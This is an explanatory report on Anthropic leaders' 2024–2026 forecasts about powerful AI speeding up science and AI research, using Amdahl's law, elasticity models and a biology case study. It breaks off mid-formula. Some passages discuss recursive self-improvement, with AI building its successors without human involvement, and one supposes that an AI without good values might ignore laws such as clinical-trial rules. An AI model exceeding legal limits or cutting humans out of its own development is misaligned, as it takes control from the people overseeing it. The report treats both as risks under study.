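# Anthropic's leaders on the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the pace of AI-driven science, 2024–2026

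## Anthropic's leaders and the ideas they use

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and code. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues founded it in 2021. Since October 2024, Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, have publicly predicted how fast AI will improve and how much it will speed up science. Amodei did so first in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted that "powerful AI" would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

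He has used the phrase in warnings as well as promises. In January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century. From 2025, he and his colleagues also spoke increasingly about AI speeding up AI research, which raises different questions than speeding up biology does.

### The speakers

Amodei, the chief executive, studied physics at Stanford and took a doctorate in biophysics and computational neuroscience at Princeton, as he recounted in an April 2026 interview with the *Financial Times* that Búsqueda, a Uruguayan weekly, carried in Spanish. As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school, he struggled to find biomarkers for cancer (measurable signs of the disease, such as a protein in the blood) and came to see AI as a way to speed up discovery. He credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with the idea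 that exponential growth in computing power would lead to human-level AI, though he does not endorse everything in Kurzweil's book. He also names AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an inspiration. He has a personal motive as well. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Because of his training, he knows more biology than most technology executives, but the experience he describes is in medical research, well before the trials and approvals that determine when a drug reaches patients.

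Kaplan, the chief science officer, is a physicist who worked on scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources used to train a model and its performance. He argues from measured trends that AI has improved predictably as companies spent more on it, so people can predict some things about the models of the next few years before anyone builds them.

Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which describes how much the company already uses Claude to develop Claude. Like Kaplan, Clark reasons from trends. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, if anything, he expected the pace to increase.

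### How a company builds a model

Claude is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set these parameters, engineers first run an enormous amount of text through the network. At each point, the network gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm compares this prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further toward answers that people prefer or that another model rates as fitting a set of written principles. Anthropic calls the second method Constitutional AI. Developers also give the model tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test, and reinforce whatever worked.

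In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company named three ingredients of better performance: training data, computation and improved algorithms. Computation, or "compute", means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and in practice it means chips, electricity and money. A scaling law ties such an ingredient to the result. In its simplest form the model's average error in predicting text, L, falls with compute, C, as

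L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same fraction, and a team can estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it. The formula covers prediction error only. It does not tell anyone which tasks a model will manage at a given level of error. For that the founders relied on a looser observation, that larger systems kept turning out to be more capable.

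A training run takes time, however talented the people behind it are. Anthropic has told investors that runs may last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

An AI agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, but runs it inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model keeps writing commands until the task is finished or a person steps in, whereas a chatbot waits for a new message after each answer. According to Anthropic's history of its work, employees used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to write short pieces of code, which they copied out by hand. Agents that could edit whole files followed in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

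Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Both include routine work and hard work. An engineer may repair a broken export button to someone else's complete specification, or may decide what a whole team should build next quarter. A researcher may carry out an experiment that a colleague designed, or may pick the problem. "Research taste" is the usual name for judgment about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Much of the disagreement about AI-driven AI research is about whether a model can acquire it.

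### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that in the version Clark set out in June 2026, each Claude would build the next one without human involvement. Scientific American described it more loosely, as systems building their successors with "little human input". The difference matters when reading a forecast, because a model that did 95 percent of the work would not meet Clark's stricter definition but might already have shortened the time between generations. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement under the stricter definition, and they did not regard it as inevitable.

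An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, but recursive self-improvement does not guarantee one. Suppose the first AI-built successor takes twelve months, and each later generation takes r times as long as the one before. If r is one half, the intervals are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. In theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years, though in practice chips, electricity or the length of a training run would stop the sequence long before that. If r is 1, a new generation arrives every twelve months, and AI builds AI without acceleration. If improvements become harder to find and r rises above 1, progress slows even without people involved. So a person can expect recursive self-improvement and still doubt the explosion, because they think r will be too high or each generation's gain too small.

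The most common measure of models' progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The research organization METR measures time horizons on a collection of tasks. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The twelve hours are the time a person would need, not how long the model ran, and Claude Opus 4.6 still failed about half the time on tasks of that length.

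Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how quickly the world changes as a result. These two speeds can differ. AI's improvement shows up in time horizons and the interval between model generations. Changes in the wider world show up in approved medicines, economic output or the way a hospital runs, and their speed depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and countries.

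Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why the two can differ so much. Speeding up one part of a process cannot make the whole take less time than the remaining parts. If a medicine takes ten years to develop and eight of those go to human trials, an AI that did everything else instantly would still leave an eight-year wait. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark write that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. They expect such bottlenecks to set the pace that most people feel, even if AI research runs as fast as its chips allow. According to Búsqueda's account of his interview with the *Financial Times*, Amodei said that AI can spread only at the speed of trust.

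The world can also change quickly without further progress in AI. Favaro and Clark expect large effects even if capabilities freeze at their mid-2026 level, because most of the economy has hardly begun to use existing models. The pace of AI progress and the pace of change in the wider world also affect each other. AI laboratories need chip factories, power stations and paying customers, which are all part of that slower-moving world.

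Amodei forecasts a century of progress in biology within ten years of powerful AI arriving. That is a claim about AI's effects on the outside world, while claims about AI training its successors are about AI development itself. A faster rise in time horizons is therefore weak evidence for the biology forecast, and a slow drug pipeline is weak evidence against automated AI research.

### What Anthropic had published before October 2024

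The main document is *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published on March 8, 2023. The company wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this could begin "perhaps in the coming decade". It extrapolated from the compute used to train the largest models, which had been growing tenfold each year, and from 2019 work by members of the future founding team showing that models improved predictably with more compute and data. Training still cost far less than a big scientific instrument such as the Large Hadron Collider, so there was room to keep scaling. In 2019 the founders had thought that several obstacles might halt progress, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text. By 2023, they wrote, reasoning and images were no longer obstacles.

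In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that the use of AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". The early signs it pointed to were models that helped researchers write code and Constitutional AI, which reduced the need for human feedback. It also expected AI to change the rate of progress in other technologies, and gave AlphaFold as the example. Amodei and his colleagues developed both themes further after 2024, and their later statements about AI building AI differed from the 2023 ones only in emphasis and dates. Anthropic also acknowledged reasons to doubt its position. It wrote that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments had been wrong, and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

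Anthropic followed the essay with the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that links the safeguards on its models to what the models can do. Amodei (2023) presented the policy to governments in Britain in November 2023, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*. A month later, in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) repeated to the United States Senate that the impact could begin in the coming decade.

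### What the speakers stand to gain

Anthropic sells the systems that its leaders make predictions about. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that "substantially all" of the company's revenue comes from AI tools, and that more than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company whose products go out of date this quickly needs customers and investors to believe that the next model will be much better. Investors' belief mattered especially in 2026, when Anthropic went public. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft registration for a share sale, three days before it published *When AI builds itself*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares began trading on November 19 after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion.

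Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found in the filing that each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Together they filed to sell $1.96 billion worth, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*. That is a little over 1 percent of their holdings, so almost all of their wealth still depended on what investors thought of Anthropic's future. They have also promised to give most of it away, 80 percent by Amodei's account, although in April 2026 they were still working out how. The promise weakens the suspicion of personal greed, but the company still needs money to train its next model.

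The researcher Andy Matuschak found *Core Views* unpersuasive partly for this reason. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, he wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a company that claimed it would resist them owed its readers a long explanation.

Anthropic's leaders also say that their product could be catastrophic, and the 2026 share prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted. Such statements can scare off customers and invite regulation, which is a reason to think the leaders mean them. A cynical reading is that the warnings are also advertising, because only a very capable system could threaten humanity. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the company played down the danger for investors. If he is right,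 Anthropic did not think fear sold shares, which somewhat weakens the cynical reading.

Anthropic's founders were extrapolating from scaling laws in 2019, before they had a company to sell. Their belief is more likely to have led them to start Anthropic than to have come from the company's finances. This is evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong, and people who have built careers on a forecast are badly placed to notice when it starts to fail.

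Outsiders cannot simply ignore claims by Anthropic's leaders, who see unreleased models and internal records that nobody else sees. How much to discount a claim depends on who can check it. METR measured a Claude model's time horizon, so that figure does not depend on Amodei's word. But Anthropic collected and selected the data behind an estimate of how much faster its own researchers work with Claude, and published that data the same week it filed to sell shares.

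## October 2024: what limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei asked what would still hold science back if the world had all the intelligence it could use. He assumed that powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon, without discussing whether or when it would, and considered the five to ten years after that.

### What counts as powerful AI

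The definition matters because it fixes the moment at which those years begin. Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, would probably resemble today's large language models, though it might have a different architecture or combine several models. It has six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
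2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can therefore order materials, give people instructions and direct experiments.
3. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design its own.
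5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together as colleagues would, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

Amodei based the speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people. They could also run a laboratory through robots or human staff. Anything that still slowed them down would not be a shortage of thinkers.

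He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems in different fields. He acknowledges that some researchers doubt that a single such ability exists. He needs the simplification because he treats intelligence as something a project can have more or less of.

### Between instant change and hardly any

Amodei rejects two extreme predictions about what such a country of geniuses would do. One is that it would transform the world within seconds or days, as superior intelligence built on itself and solved every scientific and practical problem. He answers that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that even geniuses need time to build hardware and run biological experiments.

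The opposite prediction is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because data or social obstacles already limit the pace of progress. Amodei finds this just as implausible. He can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyze it. This answer is weaker than his reply to the optimists, in which he names a mechanism, because it relies mostly on his own judgment.

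Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find out where the truth lies between the two. The marginal return to labor or land is the amount that one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help much if it has run out of planes. Suppose it has 100 planes that each need one pilot. Each of the first 100 pilots gets another plane into the air, but the next has nothing to fly, however gifted he is. The economist Tyler Cowen picked out this passage on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

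Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. The answer depends on what else limits the task, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force much if it has run out of planes.

### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five limits, starting with the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them takes a certain time no matter who designed it. Hardware, materials, existing software and conversations with people also cause delays. Scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. For a major project such as a cure for cancer, these delays may set a minimum time that more intelligence cannot shorten.

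The next factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have invented many theories but cannot choose between them, because accelerators produce so little relevant data. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Intrinsic complexity limits even a scientist with plenty of data. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the task of predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity. In general such a system is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every day, for instance, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times as precise would extend it by about twenty days.

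Constraints from humans include legal requirements on clinical trials, the behavior of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked but whose impact was greatly reduced by regulation or misplaced fear. His forecast of the pace partly assumes that AI will have good values and so will respect such constraints. An AI without good values might ignore the law, which he treats as a risk rather than a faster route to progress.

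Physical laws are the last factor. Nothing travels faster than light, and no one can unstir pudding. Chips become unreliable with too many transistors per square centimeter, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects many of these limits, though not physical laws, to loosen with time. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn. Physicists might build a bigger particle accelerator. AI might help to improve the clinical trial system, to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or to improve the science so that trials become cheaper or less necessary. In his picture, the other factors heavily limit what intelligence can do at first, but it increasingly "routes around" them, though they never quite disappear.

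Some of these routes are harder to take than others. A laboratory can adopt a better cell model on its own, but creating a new jurisdiction for trials requires a legislature to act, and building an accelerator takes money and years of construction. Amodei calls the speed and order of these changes the key question, and the list of factors is not enough to answer it. He answers it separately for each field. For biology, he guesses at least ten times the usual rate of major discoveries.

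### AI that builds better AI

Amodei discusses recursive self-improvement in the essay's tenth footnote. He thinks people will probably use powerful AI to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but he thinks its effect will eventually be limited by factors other than intelligence, and that those factors matter most to the speed of scientific progress outside AI.

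In the footnote, Amodei accepts rapid gains in AI itself and does not rule out an intelligence explosion. His claim is only about how much faster the rest of science moves when AI gets smarter. He does not put a number on "smaller" or ask whether AI research has its own limiting factors, such as chips or the length of a training run.

Two years later his co-founder Clark put his name to a paper that took the idea of self-improvement much further. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued that automated research might compress years of AI progress into months or less. But they allowed that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology significantly, because running experiments, creating supply chains for specialized materials and complying with regulation all take time. The paper's warning about an intelligence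 explosion is therefore compatible with the argument of the footnote.

### The argument as arithmetic

Amodei gives no equations. The ones below are standard, and they serve here to illustrate what his argument implies.

Written as a formula, Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of a project's time that intelligence can speed up, s is how many times faster it makes that share, and S is the speedup of the whole project. Take a project of ten years, of which four are irreducible waiting, so that p is 0.6. If AI does the other six years' work ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 4.06 years. Unlimited intelligence would bring it down to four years, a speedup of 2.5. Almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase.

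Routing around a limit means changing p instead of s. If someone finds a way to halve the four years of waiting, the same project takes 2.6 years with a tenfold speedup of the rest. With the full four years of waiting, no increase in intelligence could make the project that short.

Amdahl's law describes a single project, but a country of geniuses could run many at once. If a thousand groups of AIs each started such a project on the same day, they would have a thousand discoveries after 4.6 years and none before then. Engineers call the time until one result latency, and the number of results per year throughput. Adding groups raises throughput but doesn't change latency. How long a patient waits for a particular cure depends on latency, while "a century of progress" is closer to a measure of throughput. This explains how Amodei could be open to a thousand years of biological progress in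 five to ten years, but very skeptical of a hundred years of progress in one.

Parallel work has two limits. If each of ten discoveries depends on the one before and takes at least a year, the tenth will take at least ten years, however many other projects run alongside. And although a model is easy to copy, a thousand biology projects also need enough equipment, animals or patients for all of them.

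Amdahl's law treats the waiting as something that nothing can replace. Economists have a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function, in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another:

Y = (a × I^ρ + (1 − a) × X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is scientific output, I is intelligence, X is everything else that science needs, and a is the weight of intelligence. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, each input is useless without the other, like planes and pilots. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = I^a × X^(1 − a). The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level when both inputs have equal weight and X does not change.

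| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the intelligence | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law if p replaces a and s replaces I. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but a ceiling of 512 would hardly matter. The size of the gain therefore depends on the degree to which intelligence needs complements, not only on whether it needs them.

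Amodei guesses that AI could speed up biology tenfold. With equal weights and a fixed X, output can rise that much only if the elasticity is above about 0.77. If it is lower, intelligence must also enlarge X, by finding faster experiments or easier ways to get permission. The lower the elasticity, the more of the tenfold gain has to come from enlarging X.

### Weak links

Economists had worked on this problem well before Amodei's essay. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones built on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly grow in importance. They argued that growth therefore depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

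They applied this to research by treating it as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. With an elasticity below 1, any one task can hold back the whole. If AI takes over a further fraction of tasks and then stops, research gets a one-time boost, but under the usual assumptions the long-run growth rate stays the same, because the supply of human researchers still sets the pace. With an elasticity of 1, the long-run growth rate rises. Above 1, growth can explode, but ordinary machines would then have been enough to cause that without AI. This is one reason the three economists regard a value below 1 as the natural case. Even their model allows explosive growth if AI takes over every research task.

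One of their examples closely resembles Amodei's footnote. They divided all tasks into cognitive and physical ones, and let an AI improve its own cognitive ability until it became unlimited. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. But the AI might also invent better ways of doing physical tasks. Output explodes if those inventions have no limit, but not if productivity at physical tasks has a maximum, so an intelligence explosion alone doesn't settle whether output explodes.

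Aghion and colleagues based their caution on history. Computers had become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not accelerated. Power plants, meanwhile, had gained only modestly in efficiency and faced a physical limit on further gains. They also pointed out that if good ideas are getting scarcer, AI might be like a better fisherman at a pond with no more fish than before.

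*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An elasticity below 1 would produce such a fall, because an input that becomes very plentiful adds little when the others stay scarce.

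They also found support for the idea of routing around limits. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over new tasks, 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from bringing fast-improving machines to tasks that people used to do. The figure is shaky because the two economists had to ask ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call heroic.

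In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones wrote that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concluded that growth would accelerate only after the vast majority of such weak links had gone. Amodei's definition of powerful AI removes this link by assumption, since such an AI would choose hypotheses better than a Nobel Prize winner, but it leaves the physical links in place.

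Gains can be large even when the elasticity is low. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that cheap automation of most tasks could raise output very substantially, as a one-time change, even with severe bottlenecks, because displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, if AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and the workers stayed in their old jobs, output would double. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining half, it would quadruple. Moving workers helps where labor is scarce. A biologist freed from data analysis can run more experiments, but she cannot make a mouse age faster. According to the survey of earlier work in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues also built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

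Economists' estimates of the elasticity are for capital and labor in ordinary production. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey that arrives at 0.3 and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Intelligence is neither capital nor labor in the sense of these studies, which would count both a laboratory mouse and a server as capital. Applying the estimates to intelligence anyway, with equal weights in the formula, would put the ceiling anywhere from 1.3 to about 100 times today's output. The low end would prove nearly right the people who expect hardly any effect, while the high end would leave ample room for Amodei's forecast.

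One study does estimate how easily thinking can be substituted for another input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they could look at how far the companies shifted toward it. Their simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy substitutes. In a second model, they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had only 27 observations, and they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Even with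 better data, the result would apply to AI research and not to biology.

### Whether institutions would absorb the gain

Amodei credits Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising the serious concern that superhuman intelligence might add little because of limits set by data or social factors. He doubts that either fully holds this view, but he does not think it is crazy.

The social part of the worry is harder to answer. The results of faster research go to regulators, hospitals and planning offices that still work at their old speed. Suppose the four years of waiting in the ten-year project above are all for official approval. That wait takes up 40 percent of the project before AI, and 87 percent once AI has sped up everything else tenfold. An agency with the same staff would also receive more applications, so the wait could get longer. Institutions can hold back a technology for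 decades after engineers have made it work, as Amodei's examples of nuclear power and supersonic flight show.

His best reply, which is persuasive for drugs but doesn't help with nuclear power, is that institutions differ from field to field. He writes that medicine has an unusually strong record of putting its inventions to use. Developing a drug is cumbersome, but once it exists, people generally get it and take it. He thanks Yglesias, one of the two men who raised the worry, for suggesting the point.

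"Very little" is also a strong claim. Even with a ceiling of 2, science would produce twice as much as before, which few people would call small. The weakest part of Amodei's case is his hope that AI will help reform the institutions themselves. An AI may design an excellent system of clinical trials, but voters and legislators would still have to accept it. He writes in another footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence. If he is right, some of the delay protects people from that turbulence, and removing it would do some harm. The worry casts more doubt on Amodei's dates for when people will benefit than on his expectation of faster discovery.

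### Whether the geniuses would stay at genius level

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei from the opposite side. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay of January 2026, asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in the world in about 2027. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that such a country would obviously go straight into full recursive self-improvement. It would quickly solve robotics, get more out of its computers and develop other new technologies. He thinks that asking what it would do over a period of years in a "steady state" is mostly the wrong question.

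This criticism of the 2024 essay is only partly fair, because the tenth footnote describes AI as getting smarter all along. Amodei can also reply that further intelligence may not matter much. With an elasticity of 0.5 and nothing else changing, going from ten times to a hundred times the intelligence raises output only from 1.8 to about 2.0, so a country of super-geniuses would do little more science than a country of geniuses.

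But Mowshowitz expects other things to change. Robots do physical work, so a country of geniuses that solved robotics would enlarge X, the input that was supposed to hold it back. Amodei agrees that intelligence will loosen such limits and expects this to take years. He bases his estimate of how many years on what a human biologist can imagine, and an AI well beyond genius might find faster methods. It is hard to dismiss that possibility by listing today's bottlenecks. However, robots cannot make cells divide faster, and someone still has to build them.

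Self-improvement may have limiting factors too, which is the best reply to the claim that it would happen at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several things that could slow it, including shortages of human labor, data, and compute for experiments and training. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and they describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Whitfill and Wu show that the effect of limited compute depends on the elasticity in AI research. If it is near zero, millions of AI researchers with no additional large experiments would barely improve the algorithms. If it is 2.58, an intelligence explosion is plausible, provided that new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

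Even so, a delay of a year or two would do little to answer the objection to Amodei's forecast. The forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and for most of that time the AI might be far beyond the level he defines.

The objection is stronger when applied to AI's dangers than to its medical benefits. *The Adolescence of Technology* is an essay about risk, and a hostile country of geniuses would not have to wait for clinical trials. Jones similarly argues that weak links delay AI's benefits, because nearly all links have to improve before growth accelerates, but may bring its harms forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is a malicious person who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

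## October 2024: a century of biology in five to ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* is most specific about biology and medicine. Amodei predicts that within a few years of powerful AI arriving, these fields will advance as much as they would have in the whole of the 21st century without it. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, in which case medicine would defeat most diseases by sometime between 2031 and 2036. He admits that he used no rigorous method and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

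### A virtual biologist

Many biologists distrust such promises. Amodei writes that over the past 30 years, mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists have done well in biology but have not transformed it as they once hoped to. The usual complaint is that AI can analyze data but cannot produce more of it or improve its quality. Good data is scarce because a cell does thousands of things at once and experiments rarely isolate the one that matters. When Amodei collected data on proteins, he often could not tell from it what type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell.

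He answers that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do. It would design experiments, invent ways of measuring things, and operate laboratory robots or direct people as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It could also collect better data, whereas a program that analyzes data speeds up only one stage of research.

Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. Most of his examples are tools, including CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes, cheap reading and writing of DNA, and optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. He also lists mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. The tools help with the shortage of good data. For example, a researcher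 who can switch off a single gene can see what it does without separating its effects from those of everything else in the cell.

His central claim is that biology could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast if it had many more talented, creative researchers. He gives three reasons for thinking that a shortage of such researchers holds the field back.

The same few people tend to make the discoveries. Amodei takes this as a sign of skill, since luck would spread the successes more evenly. But a scientist with one famous discovery also gets more money, better students and a bigger laboratory, which may help explain the next one.

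He also argues that scientists could often have made discoveries years earlier. He writes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. The delay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because biologists spent some of those years finding out what CRISPR was. They noticed the odd repeated DNA in the 1980s but did not demonstrate its role in immunity until 2007, five years before the breakthrough in gene editing. In other cases, such as mRNA vaccines, Amodei says that someone had the idea but the scientific community did not support it. More geniuses would not solve that problem unless they could also pay for their own experiments.

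Finally, he observes that many successful projects were scrappy, or afterthoughts that nobody expected much from. This suggests ingenuity mattered more than money. But a list of great discoveries leaves out the scrappy projects that failed, so it cannot show how often ingenuity on a small budget is enough.

Amodei thinks that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, and that hundreds could be made by connecting things biologists already know. This matters because even a huge supply of talent would not help much if each discovery had to wait for the one before. He offers AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though he acknowledges that it is a narrow tool.

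The forecast's arithmetic counts only major discoveries. At ten a year, biology would make 50 in five years and 100 in ten, as many as it now makes in 50 to 100 years. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and AI leaves the other half at its present pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. The forecast therefore also depends on Amodei's claim that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. That is plausible for basic science, where a new microscope can lead to thousands of findings, but less so for medicine, where a finding still has to become a drug and pass its trials.

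### Why not a century in one year

Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because biologists cannot work out everything by logic alone. They have to repeat experiments and learn from each round before planning the next.

Suppose each round of experiments takes a year, so ten years allow only ten successive rounds, however many experiments run in parallel. Suppose also that the next century of ordinary biology would bring 100 major discoveries, of which 60 need three successive rounds, 30 need six and 10 need twelve. If AI started work on all of them on the same day, biology would have none after one year, 60 after three and 90 after six. It would still have 90 after ten years, because the last ten discoveries would take twelve years.

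With 1,000 independent discoveries to make, in the same proportions, 900 would arrive within ten years but none in the first. This is why Amodei can imagine 1,000 years of progress in a decade but doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. The example leaves out equipment shortages and discoveries that depend on earlier ones, both of which would lower the number made within ten years.

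AI might reduce the number of rounds by learning more from each. In the example, cutting twelve rounds to ten would bring the last discoveries inside the decade. Rounds also vary widely in length. According to Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, putting a gene for a glowing protein into bacteria takes a few days, while more interesting experiments need at least a week of labor. A decade fits about 500 one-week rounds. But a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so a team that waits to see whether a drug extends its life gets only three to five rounds in that time. Aging, where Amodei makes his boldest prediction, is therefore one of the hardest areas to speed up.

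### Clinical trials

Amodei blames some of the slowness of clinical trials on bureaucracy and much of the rest on weak drugs. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

Statistics supports him on this. For a simple trial that compares two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is

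n ≈ 16 / d²

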